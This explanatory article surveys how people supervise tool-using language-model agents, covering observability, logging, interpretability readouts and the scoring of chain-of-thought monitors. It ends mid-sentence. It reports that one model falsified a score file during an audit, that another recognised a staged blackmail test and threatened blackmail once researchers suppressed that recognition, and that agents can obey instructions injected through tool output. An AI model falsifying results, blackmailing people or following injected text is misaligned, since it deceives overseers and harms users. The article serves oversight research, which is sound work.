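# Human Oversight and Steerability of Tool-Using Language-Model Agents under Partial Observability

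## What does it mean to supervise an agent that can be only partly seen?

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools. An ordinary program passes the model's requests to a shell, a browser, a database or a payment service, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. Companies use such agents to repair software, search the web and run analyses, and a single task can take hundreds of steps without human input. Human oversight means that a person, the supervisor, remains responsible for keeping the agent on its goal and has some means of doing so.

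Supervising an agent under partial observability means making decisions while seeing only part of the state that matters to them. Few supervisors read everything an agent does, most of what happens inside the model is hidden from them, and the effects of its work may appear days later or on someone else's machine. Two older bodies of theory address this kind of problem. Operations research has a formal account of how to act when nobody can see the true state of the world. Control theory defines exactly what an outsider can learn about a system from its outputs (observability) and which states an outsider can steer it into (controllability). *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov et al., 2026) surveys recent work that applies control theory to language models, including studies that analyse a model's internal representations in these terms.

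### One task, cycle by cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent's cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer. A program around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the tools and handles interaction with the user. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the permissions in force, the working directory and the user's request. The model then writes a response. If the response is a message for the user, the cycle ends. Otherwise, it contains a tool call, which is a request to run something outside the model, such as a shell command or a search. The harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The agent's trajectory is the sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results in one task.

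In an invented but ordinary case, a programmer asks the agent to clean up a code repository by deleting what is no longer used, while keeping the tests passing. In the first cycle, the model writes a few lines of reasoning, its chain of thought, about needing to find out what is there. It then requests a list of the files, which is added to the prompt. In the second, it picks out an export script that looks abandoned and requests a search for the script's name across the repository. The search finds nothing. In the third, it requests the deletion of that script and a second one with a similar name, and the shell returns no error. In the fourth, it requests a run of the test suite, and every test passes. In the fifth, it requests no tool and reports in a closing message that it has removed two unused scripts and that all tests pass.

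Suppose that a scheduled job on another machine runs the export script every Sunday night. The closing message is then right about the tests but wrong about the script, and no search of the repository could have revealed the error. The agent never searched for the second script's name. The message doesn't mention this, but anyone who read the tool calls could see it.

Some details of Codex's design affect how much of this a person can see. Bolin notes that a coding agent's primary output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, in which case the closing message is only a report on that code. The harness receives the model's reasoning as a summary and an encrypted block. OpenAI's server can decrypt the block for use in later steps, but the person at the terminal can read only the summary. The model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can use in one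 call, also limits the prompt's length, so Codex replaces a conversation that passes a set length with a shorter list of items. An early version used a plain-text summary for this. The current version includes an encrypted item instead, which is more efficient but which the supervisor cannot read.

### Two kinds of blindness

The standard formal description of acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain it with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building where many corridors look alike. A POMDP has six parts: a set of states of the world; a set of actions; a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; a reward for each action in each state;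 a set of observations; and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. Without the observations and the observation function, it is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the current state.

A robot that cannot see its state can keep a belief state instead, a probability for every state it might be in. After each action and observation it computes a new belief b′ from the old belief b:

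b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts where the action probably led, the factor O weights each possibility by how well it fits the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares in which only the third, the goal, looks different from the rest. A step east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the robot the opposite way, and a robot that walks into the end of the corridor stays where it is. The robot starts in square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, steps east and does not see the goal. Its belief in those three squares should then be 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After it steps east again and still does not see the goal, its belief should be 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot can now tell that it is probably in square 4, even though both observations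 were the same.

The belief state, if computed correctly, contains everything from the robot's past that is relevant to its current position. The formalism also treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information the same way, because most actions do some of both. For example, stopping to ask for directions delays the robot, and it may learn by driving on that the corridor is a dead end.

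Research on language-model agents has adopted this description with few changes. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses a version in which observations and actions are text and the tools belong to the environment. It splits the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, between the base model and the scaffold, or harness. The split matters because a supervisor can read and change the harness like any other program. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes the loop in more detail. At each step the agent receives a partial observation, merges it into memory along with its previous reasoning and the feedback from its last action, samples new reasoning, and then samples an action conditioned on that reasoning. The equations define the action as dependent on the written reasoning, but experiments are needed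 to establish whether a real model's actions follow its reasoning that closely.

In this picture the agent cannot see parts of the world, as with the Sunday job, and it also has limited information about itself. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) notes that such an agent can access only a bounded window of its own history, that its progress on the task is hidden, and that feedback in training is typically a single reward at the end. The agent works from the text in its context window and the model's interpretation of that text, rather than from an explicit table of probabilities like the robot's. Majumdar (2026), in *Sparsity Is Necessary*, treats the model as an approximate compressor of beliefs and proves that, in his setting, compression errors lower performance by an amount at most proportional to their size. The proof needs several assumptions,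 chiefly that only a few of the available tools matter to the task, and it does not establish how large the errors of present models are.

For the supervisor, the hidden state includes the agent as well as the world. The supervisor can't directly see what is in the agent's context, what the model has computed from it, or what the agent is about to do. They observe only the records and effects that happen to reach them, and they can act by giving instructions, setting permissions or stopping the agent. We can model this as a second POMDP around the agent's own.

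The agent and the supervisor lack different information. In the repository, the agent's context showed that nobody had searched for the second script, but a supervisor who read only the closing message would not have known this. The supervisor may well have known about the Sunday job, which the agent had no way to find. A question before the deletion would have brought these facts together, but it would have required an interruption.

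### What a supervisor may see, and what a supervisor may do

Five channels can carry information from the agent to the supervisor.

| Channel | What it carries | In the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The agent's own account of the result | Two unused scripts removed, all tests pass |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent requested and what came back | Two deletions, but a search for only one name |
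| Chain of thought | The text the model wrote before acting, or a summary of it | Perhaps a remark that the second script looks like an old copy |
| Activations | The numbers inside the model as it computes | Perhaps a sign of whether the model takes the second script to be in use |
| Effects in the world | What changed outside the agent | An export that fails to appear on Monday |

The supervisor cares about the effects of the agent's actions, but these appear last. Tool calls are visible early enough for the supervisor to intervene, but a long task produces hundreds of them, more than most people will read. Many set-ups therefore include a monitor, which is an automated system, usually another model, that reads the agent's record and raises alarms or blocks actions. A supervisor who relies on a monitor sees the agent only indirectly, and the monitor can make its own errors.

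A model's activations are available only to people who run it themselves or whose provider grants access, and reading them takes special methods. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes an agent whose model forms a hidden representation at every layer at each step, then uses these to compute a probability for each available action. A fact can be present in the representation without governing the action, which is the dissociation the title refers to. A supervisor who found in the activations that the model "knew" the script was in use would still not know whether the agent was going to delete the script.

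In the other direction, the supervisor can instruct the agent, set its permissions, approve or refuse single actions, interrupt it, or shut it down.

An instruction is text in the prompt. In Codex, every item in the prompt has a role that indicates its weight, from system (highest) through developer and user to assistant (lowest), but nothing guarantees that the model will comply. People who control the model's computation can also alter it directly. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes prompt-based steering, which puts a description of the desired concept before the input, from activation-based steering, which uses a vector for that concept to change the model's intermediate activations while it runs.

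Permissions limit what a tool call can do, whatever the model writes. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, an environment with restricted file and network access. The prompt includes these limits and instructions on when to ask the user for permission, and Codex appends a new message if the user changes the settings during a task. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Bolin points out that tools from other servers have to enforce their own limits, so a supervisor who knows only that the sandbox is on may wrongly assume that it restricts all of the agent's tools.

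Approval means that the harness holds an action back until the supervisor agrees to it. Every request takes some of the supervisor's attention, so an agent that asks about everything is of little use. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a setting in which an agent chooses between acting and asking, an overseer chooses whether to oversee, and both are penalized for caution. In ten training runs on scenarios derived from ToolEmu, a test bed that simulates tools, the agent learned to ask in at least 97.9% of risky states and the overseer learned to step in at least 98% of the time. In safe states both rates started at around 40–50% and typically fell below 10%, although in one run the agent still asked in 19.3% of safe states and earned less reward as a result. These results show that two learners can divide the work sensibly, but they are weak evidence about human supervisors, since the overseer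 was itself a learning program and the ten runs are the successful ones. The scenarios are also ordinary Markov decision processes, in which the current state is fully visible, whereas a supervisor who sees only part of an agent's work must first find out whether the state is risky.

An interruption stops the loop so that the supervisor can redirect the agent, and a shutdown ends the loop. Neither reverses what the agent has already done. If the supervisor stops the agent after the third cycle, both scripts are still gone, and a process that the agent started in the background may well keep running.

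### Observability, controllability and steerability

Control theory defines exactly what it means to be able to see and steer a system. Rutgers' *Controllability and Observability*, a textbook chapter, traces the two concepts to R. Kalman's work in 1960. A system is observable if an outsider can work out its internal state from its outputs over time. It is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any starting state to any desired one in finite time. For linear systems, in which each new state is a fixed weighted sum of the old state and the input, each property can be checked by computing the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its linearly independent rows or columns.

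Two numbers are enough for an example. Let the repository agent have a constant drift *d*, the number of files it wrongly deletes in each cycle, and let *e* be the accumulated deviation, the number of files wrongly missing so far. From one cycle to the next:

d′ = d

e′ = e + d

For the state (d, e), the transition matrix A has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). This system is an illustration and does not describe how a language model behaves. A real agent's tendencies are not a single constant number, do not accumulate linearly, and do not respond to correction by a known amount.

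To test observability, we write the supervisor's reading as a row C, whose entries are the weights of *d* and *e* in that reading. Beneath it we put the row CA, which gives the next cycle's reading in terms of the original state. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has as many independent rows as there are state variables, here two.

A supervisor who counts missing files sees *e*, so C is (0, 1) and CA is (1, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the supervisor can recover both the drift and *e*. This takes two readings, because the first alone is consistent with any drift. If five files are missing at the first reading and seven at the second, the drift is 7 − 5 = 2.

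A supervisor who sees only *d* can measure the agent's habit exactly but cannot tell how many files are missing. Now C is (1, 0) and CA is also (1, 0), so the rank is 1. The readings are 2, 2, 2 whether five files are missing or five hundred, and watching longer does not help. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, calls a state unobservable if a system that starts there gives the same output, under every input, as one that starts at zero. A repository with forty files missing and no present drift is in such a state, because its readings match those of an intact one.

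For control, the corresponding test uses the columns B and AB. B gives an input's immediate effect, and AB gives its effect one cycle later. A corrected instruction acts directly on the drift, so B is (1, 0) and AB is (1, 1). The matrix with these columns has rank 2, so one input can control both the drift and the number of missing files. Suppose the drift is 2 and five files are missing. An input of −9 changes the drift to −7, while the old drift raises the number of missing files to seven. In the next cycle, the agent restores all seven files, and an input of +7 brings the drift to zero. Setting the drift to zero in the first cycle would have prevented later losses but left seven files missing.

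Restoring files from a backup acts on the deviation. B and AB are both (0, 1), so the rank is 1. The supervisor can replace every missing file, but two more disappear each cycle for as long as the agent runs. The reachable set, the states that allowed inputs can produce from a given starting state, contains every value of *e* but only one value of *d*.

Some authors reserve "controllability" for the ability to bring any state to zero and use "reachability" for the ability to get from zero to any state. According to a course handout from Purdue, the two are equivalent in discrete time when the transition matrix is nonsingular, as it is here (its determinant is 1). Engineers also often accept less than full observability or controllability. Rutgers defines a system as detectable if its unstable parts are observable and stabilizable if its unstable parts are controllable, so parts that decay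 on their own can be ignored. The example has no such parts, because missing files do not come back on their own and the drift does not fade.

The things a supervisor can see may also differ from the things they can change. A supervisor who counts the missing files but can only restore them knows the drift exactly after two readings, yet cannot correct it. If the supervisor instead sees and corrects only the drift, they can bring it to zero without ever learning how many files have gone missing.

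Steerability is how reliably and precisely a supervisor's instructions change what the agent does, including in the middle of a task. It is a matter of degree, whereas both rank tests give only a yes-or-no result. Suppose an instruction moves the drift by only a tenth of its nominal size. B becomes (0.1, 0) and the rank is still 2, so the system is still controllable, but the correction above now takes inputs of −90 and +70. If the instruction works only some of the time, the supervisor cannot work out the right input in advance.

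The literature uses "steerability" in more than one sense. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as how effectively engineering interventions, including training, prompts, permissions and live monitoring, can change a system's behaviour. It distinguishes authorized steerability, the ability of builders and users to get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorized steerability, the ability of attackers to elicit behaviour that the builders disallow. The two are closely linked in an agent with tools. Arunkumar and colleagues describe how malicious instructions in a web page or a tool's output can reach an agent that then obeys them, and the same readiness to follow text makes the agent useful to its supervisor. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies* also argues that growing capability does not by itself make a loss of steerability inevitable,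 though it does not claim that control is guaranteed.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* judges single responses by whether the steered text expresses the target concept better while remaining fluent and following instructions, so it doesn't cover the middle of a task. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) comes closer to what a supervisor needs. It defines steerability as the agent's ability to expose and respond to human control signals throughout its work, which requires the agent to recognise when the work could go in different directions and ask the user to choose. The paper finds current coding agents weak at this. In the repository, such a point came just before the third cycle's deletion, when a supervisor who knew about the Sunday job could have saved the script with one sentence. The paper measures an agent's response to a control signal by comparing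 its actions with a reference trajectory that reflects the intended change. That reference would be easy to write for "keep the export script", but many different trajectories would be acceptable for "clean up the repository", and the score would depend on which one the evaluator had in mind.

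## Can an agent's internal state be recovered from its record?

A supervisor who did not watch an agent at work has to judge it from its record. Whether that record fixes the agent's internal state is a question of observability, and Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, work it out for language models. They find that the text a model has read and written determines its state completely, as long as the observer can see all of that text. If part of it is hidden, several different states can lie behind the same visible output. (The "feelings" of the title are internal trajectories that leave no trace in the output, a definition the paper adapts from the American Psychological Association, partly in jest.)

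### The context window as the state

Liu and colleagues treat a model as a system that moves from one state to the next with every token it writes. The state x(t) is the context window, the last c tokens. The trained network φ turns the window into activations y(t), and an output map π turns those into the next token u(t). That token joins the end of the window and the oldest one drops out:

y(t) = φ(x(t))

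u(t) = π(y(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) without its oldest token, followed by u(t)

An outsider sees only the tokens u(t). Infinitely many activation vectors lead to the same token, so a single token reveals little about y(t). But the model in these equations has no memory apart from its context window, so it carries only text from one step to the next, and the outsider has seen the part of that text that the model wrote.

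For example, a three-token window might start as *a, b, c*, which the outsider has never seen. The model writes *d*, and the window becomes *b, c, d*. After the model has also written *e* and *f*, the window is *d, e, f*, and the outsider knows all of it. The paper's theorem generalizes this to any deterministic φ and π. After t steps the outsider knows the last t tokens of the window, and after c steps the whole window.

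Control theorists call this reconstructibility because it recovers the current state but not necessarily the starting state. Strict observability also requires the starting state, which the outsider has if someone shows them the initial prompt. They then know the context window at every step, and anyone with the network can compute the activations from it, so exactly one state trajectory fits the visible text.

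To see what hidden text does to this result, Liu and colleagues put an extra token s in front of the window. It stands for a system prompt, the instructions that a provider places before the user's own. For a visible prompt p and a visible output u, they define the set of trajectories that an outsider cannot tell apart:

I(u | p) = all activation trajectories y that some hidden s can produce from p, and for which π(y) = u at every step

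The model is observable for that prompt if this set has one member. If two possible hidden tokens lead to the same text through different activations, the set has at least two. Waiting for c steps no longer helps, because s stays in front of the window and never appears in the output. The rank test for linear systems doesn't help either, because tokens are discrete, so we have to search through the candidates.

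The paper carries out this search on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, two small, older models, with 100 possible hidden tokens and up to 100 tokens of visible output. The largest group of hidden tokens that gave identical output contained 35% of the candidates in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden element was an average of ten random tokens, which corresponds to no word, the shares were 70% and 15%. The results depend heavily on the visible prompt. An input optimised to distinguish hidden tokens cut the largest group in GPT-2 to about 1% of 1,000 candidates, so around ten still gave identical output.

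These percentages probably don't carry over to present agents. A single stray token may hardly influence a long continuation, whereas a system prompt of several pages is likely to leave more traces in what the model writes. There are also vastly more possible prompts of that length than single tokens. The argument that hidden text enlarges the set does not depend on the percentages. Outputs that have been identical so far can also differ later. Liu and colleagues constructed hidden inputs whose output matched that of a harmless one for a stretch and then diverged from it.

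### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes a deterministic model, and the experiments always take the highest-scoring token. Deployed models usually draw the next token at random from a probability distribution. This makes no difference if the record contains all the text, because the drawn tokens are in it. When some text is hidden, almost any output has some probability under almost any hidden context, so the supervisor can rarely rule a context out and has to estimate how likely each one is, as the robot in the corridor did with its possible positions. Running the task many times would improve those estimates, but a supervisor normally has only one run.

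Another assumption is that the model feeds only text back to itself. Liu and colleagues prove that if models instead feed back vectors of arbitrary numbers, there are some whose starting and current states can't be recovered, no matter how long someone observes them. The proof constructs a case in which the visible output stays constant whatever the starting state, so it shows only that some of these designs are opaque.

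The assumption that most plainly fails for agents is that the model writes every new token in the window, since tool results enter the window too. If w(t) is everything that arrives from outside at step t, the outsider needs every w(t) as well as every u(t). The outsider also can't count on old text leaving the window, because the harness resends the initial instructions in every cycle and many tasks end long before the window is full.

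### What an agent's record leaves out

Liu and colleagues study the case of system prompts, which many companies do not show to users. The encrypted items in Codex's prompts are also hidden from users. Tool results are missing when a log lists only the calls. Such a log would show that the repository agent searched for the export script's name, but not that it found nothing.

Memory files, which are notes an agent saves in one session and reads in a later one, can carry hidden state from one task to another. Even a complete transcript of today's work may therefore omit a note from last week that explains it. The paper includes a rough counterpart in which the model fed a compressed trace of its earlier activations back to itself. The outsider knew the starting token but not how much of the trace the model kept, and could not distinguish between settings that produced identical output. The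 largest group of such settings made up about 80% of the candidates in GPT-2 and 30% in LLaMA-2-7B.

When an agent receives a message from another agent, the supervisor needs only the message's text to reconstruct the recipient's state, but also needs the sender's record to find out why the other agent sent it.

Suppose the repository agent reads a memory file that is not in the supervisor's record, and that the file contains one of two notes.

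| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden note | The owner has confirmed that the old export scripts are retired | The owner dislikes being asked before deletions |
| Visible tool calls | One search, two deletions, one test run | The same |
| Closing message | Two unused scripts removed, all tests pass | The same |
| Next request: tidy the customer data | Asks before deleting anything | Deletes without asking |

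The deletions rest on good information in context A and on a preference about interruptions in context B. The supervisor can't see which context applies until the next request, when the difference may have serious consequences. Suppose the supervisor considers both notes equally likely, and the agent would produce this transcript with probability 0.90 in context A and 0.99 in context B. After reading the transcript, the supervisor should put the probability of B at 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. The transcript of a whole task has raised the estimate by only two percentage points, whereas a copy of the memory file would have shown which note the agent had.

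Missing inputs make reconstruction harder than missing outputs do. Someone who has the weights and every input to a deterministic model can regenerate a missing output by running the model again. A tool result is an input, and they can regenerate a missing one only if the tool still gives the same answer, which it often won't after a deletion.

### Recomputing a state and reading it

Anyone with the complete text and the weights can rerun the network over the transcript and recover the activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A hypothetical but plausible model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer would produce 480,000 numbers per token, or 48 billion for a trajectory of 100,000 tokens. Observability guarantees that someone could compute these numbers, but they are unlabeled, so computing them does not by itself show whether the agent believed the export script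 was in use.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read part of this state. They look for verbalizable information, which *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines as what a model does not output but could output if asked. At each layer the model holds a vector h for each token. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in that vector would change the model's final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones. On a single prompt, the answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts, so that it reflects what the vector generally disposes the model to say and not how one prompt happens to use it:

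J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) ÷ ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here ℓ is the layer, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The readout is a ranked list of words. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while under instructions to work out 3² − 2 silently. The list contained "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", but a transcript would contain only the sentence about the painting.

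A word on the list might accompany the model's reasoning without affecting it, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether changing the internal representation changed the answer. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. They split each concept's internal representation into the part the lens can express, about 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the part the lens can express put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The readout therefore picks up something the model uses, at least when it reports on itself.

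The method has also revealed things a supervisor would want to know. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead falsified the score file. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. In a staged test of whether Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail an executive, the readout contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, a sign that it recognised it was being tested (evaluation awareness). The unmodified model never threatened blackmail, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed these representations. A transcript of the unmodified model's behaviour alone would therefore have given too favourable a picture.

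However, much of the state remains unread. The set of activations that a few lens words can express, which the paper calls the J-space, never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. About 25 words are meaningfully active at a time. Variance is a poor measure of importance, and the features outside the J-space are mostly low-level ones, such as syntax and bookkeeping, so the unread part matters less to a supervisor than its share of the variance implies. But some of it still affects behaviour. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the readout of a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Both tasks used the model's knowledge of the language, but only naming it went through the part that the lens can read.

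That is largely why Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Training could reinforce a harmful habit until it runs as automatically as the Spanish did. The lens can also name only concepts with single-token names. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot make sense of some later ones. The lens does not show how concepts relate to each other, so if a readout for the repository agent contained "script", "unused" and "check", the agent might have checked or might have decided not to.

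Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, but there is some outside support. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model. Dehaene and Naccache, both neuroscientists, also warn that the 25 active words overlap in meaning and may amount to only one or two coherent ideas per layer. They cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually done so, which is why asking an agent about its internal state can't replace reading that state.

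One result suggests that ordinary transcripts can capture some of a model's reasoning. Suppressing the J-space hurt the model's performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally, and anything it writes down can be logged.

### What a useful record contains

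In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) consider the record from a governance perspective. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and propose obtaining it through agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier lets other parties know that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It can be as simple as a header on a request to a bank. The deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, can also attach an "agent card" that lists the underlying model's test results, the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and the people responsible for it. Much of this context would otherwise be missing from the record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that identifiers should distinguish individual instances. If ten copies of the same model work on one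 repository, a supervisor who knows only that "the coding agent" deleted something can't tell which copy's context to check.

Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can hold an action until the user approves it, as banks do with suspicious payments. It doesn't require a log, which makes it attractive to customers with confidential data. But it can only catch problems that are recognisable at the time, such as a breach of a clear rule or a payment above a set limit. A monitor on the repository agent could have flagged the deletion of a file that nobody had searched for, but not the missing export.

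Activity logs are for problems of that kind, which only come to light later. They record some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including tool use, reasoning and changes to its memory. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends logging the full execution chain, including messages between agents, intermediate outputs and relevant context, so that investigators can reconstruct how a failure happened. The analysis by Liu and colleagues suggests a stricter standard, in which the log contains every piece of text that entered the model's context window, in order, and the exact version of the model. The log can then omit the activations. At two bytes per number, the activations of the hypothetical model above would take up 96 gigabytes, while the text that produced them takes up less than one megabyte.

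No single party necessarily holds all of this.

| Holder | What they can record | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | All inputs and outputs of the agent, including the system prompt | Effects inside other companies' systems |
| Tool provider | Requests to its own service and what they did there | The rest of the trajectory |
| User | Their own instructions and whatever the product displays | Hidden prompts and full reasoning |

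Chan and colleagues point out that the deployer may choose not to store what it can see. If users run an agent themselves, there may be no deployer, and a complete record depends on whether they are willing to keep one. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a shorter summary of the paper, Chan suggests that tool providers could refuse agents whose operators cannot prove they have visibility measures in place. He also warns that such requirements could lock people into approved deployers.

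### Costs and privacy

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents check the identities and credit histories of new clients. They argue that logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive to store and process, and that the data is spread across companies that do not share it. They give no figure for storage. Processing is probably harder, because someone who knows banking has to spend time reviewing what the automated checks flag.

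Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the level of detail to the risk, so that an agent that summarises meetings gets less scrutiny than one that checks loan applications. This can work very well for automated checks. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers, which screen model outputs for policy violations, from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first check flagged. Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network security, where engineers may log one packet in a thousand. Such sampling is good for estimating how often something happens across many agents, but useless for reconstructing what one agent knew when it deleted a file. A high-risk agent therefore needs a complete log, even if hardly anyone reads it.

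Privacy limits how much of an agent's activity can be recorded, regardless of budget. An agent that handles someone's email, files and payments produces a log that is close to a record of that person's life, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use it for surveillance. One remedy is to record less, for example by logging that an agent used a tool but not what it sent or received. However, hiding tool results in this way makes the agent's state unrecoverable. Restricting access to the log preserves more of the record. Chan and colleagues suggest that most parties might see only aggregated or anonymised data, while an investigator could obtain identifiable records by showing a compelling need or getting approval from an independent adjudicator.

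Deleting logs is harder to reconcile with oversight. Chan and colleagues report that some cloud providers offer business customers a no-logging option, and that Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. If the repository agent deletes the export script on a Tuesday, the scheduled job fails on Sunday night and someone notices on Monday, six days later. By then the deployer's log would be gone. The supervisor might still have a copy of the transcript, but without the system prompt.

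## How is the visibility of an agent's reasoning and actions measured?

A complete log helps a supervisor only if a person or program monitoring the agent can find the problem in it. Monitorability measures how accurately such a monitor can predict some property of the agent's behaviour from the part of the record it can see. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats this as a joint property of agent and monitor. A more capable monitor can get more out of the same transcript, and some agents produce transcripts that are harder to use. A claim that an agent is monitorable is therefore incomplete without specifying the monitor, the property and the material the monitor reads.

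The repository agent's tool calls show whether it searched for a script's name before deleting it, but not whether it had reason to think the script was still in use. Its chain of thought might show that, if the model wrote down its doubt in words the monitor can interpret.

Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, which requires the chain of thought to reflect the model's real internal process. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and never writes that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is incomplete, but a monitor that can do the same calculation doesn't need the missing step. Monitoring fails when information the monitor needs is missing or is in a form it can't read. Faithfulness is also very hard to test because nobody has the true internal process to compare the text with,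 whereas a monitor's prediction can at least be checked against what the agent did.

### One score for two kinds of error

A monitor can miss a bad session, and it can raise an alarm over a good one. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad sessions that set off an alarm. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of good sessions that don't. OpenAI's score multiplies them:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

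The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of this product. A monitor that always raises an alarm has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that never raises an alarm also scores 0. One that raises alarms at random with probability p has a TPR of p and a TNR of 1 − p, so it scores p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Scores can look low to readers used to percentages, since a monitor that is right about 70% of bad sessions and 70% of good ones scores only 0.49.

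G-mean² is a better measure than accuracy. Each of its factors uses only the bad sessions or only the good ones, so the proportion of bad sessions doesn't affect the score. Accuracy changes with how often an agent misbehaves, so it is unsuitable for comparing two agents. It can also be high for a monitor that never raises an alarm, which is right 99.9% of the time if 10 sessions in 10,000 are bad.

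Some researchers use scores that don't count false alarms. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses one that rises with the share of relevant cases the monitor flags, up to a maximum of 1. A monitor that always raises an alarm would score 1, so these figures are not comparable with those from a scale that counts false alarms.

### What the alarms are worth

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its g-mean² is high. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 sessions, of which 10 are bad, and the monitor has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.99. Its g-mean² is 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.89, but on average it would raise about 100 false alarms and 9 true ones.

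| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad sessions | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 good sessions | about 100 | about 9,890 |

Only 9 of about 109 alarms (roughly 8%) are true. The monitor is still very useful, because at 15 minutes per session a supervisor could review every alarm in about 27 hours, whereas reading all 10,000 sessions would take 2,500 hours. But supervisors who get this many false alarms may stop looking carefully.

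The score barely reflects this problem. Raising the TNR from 0.99 to 0.999 would cut the false alarms to about 10 and make almost half of all alarms true, but g-mean² would rise by less than 0.01. Swapping the original rates, to a TPR of 0.99 and a TNR of 0.90, would not change the score, but the supervisor would face about 1,000 false alarms and only 1% of the alarms would be true. Predicting how much human attention a monitor will require takes both rates and an estimate of how rare bad sessions are.

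A rate of one bad session in a thousand is plausible. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had its new model continue 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation. A monitor flagged 34 responses as seriously misaligned, or about one in 1,600. Some of those flags may be false, and the monitor may have missed other cases, so this is only a rough estimate of the true rate.

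If a second monitor with the same two rates and fully independent errors checked the first one's alarms, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 true alarms and only one of the 100 false ones. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because two similar models may well misjudge the same transcripts.

### How to know the right answer

To score a monitor, testers have to know what the agent did and why. The reason is harder to determine, because a model whose chain of thought never mentions a hint in the prompt may have ignored the hint or used it without saying so. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced OpenAI's suite, addresses this by choosing tasks whose results reveal the reason. The suite has 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 environments.

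In an intervention evaluation, testers change one thing in the agent's input and observe whether its behaviour changes. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question many times both with and without a note saying that an expert favours option B. If the model picks B far more often with the note, the note must have influenced it, and the monitor should be able to detect that influence.

The testers still can't tell which of the individual answers the note caused, because the model sometimes picks B anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore work with shares. If p₀ is the rate of B without the note and p₁ the rate with it, then

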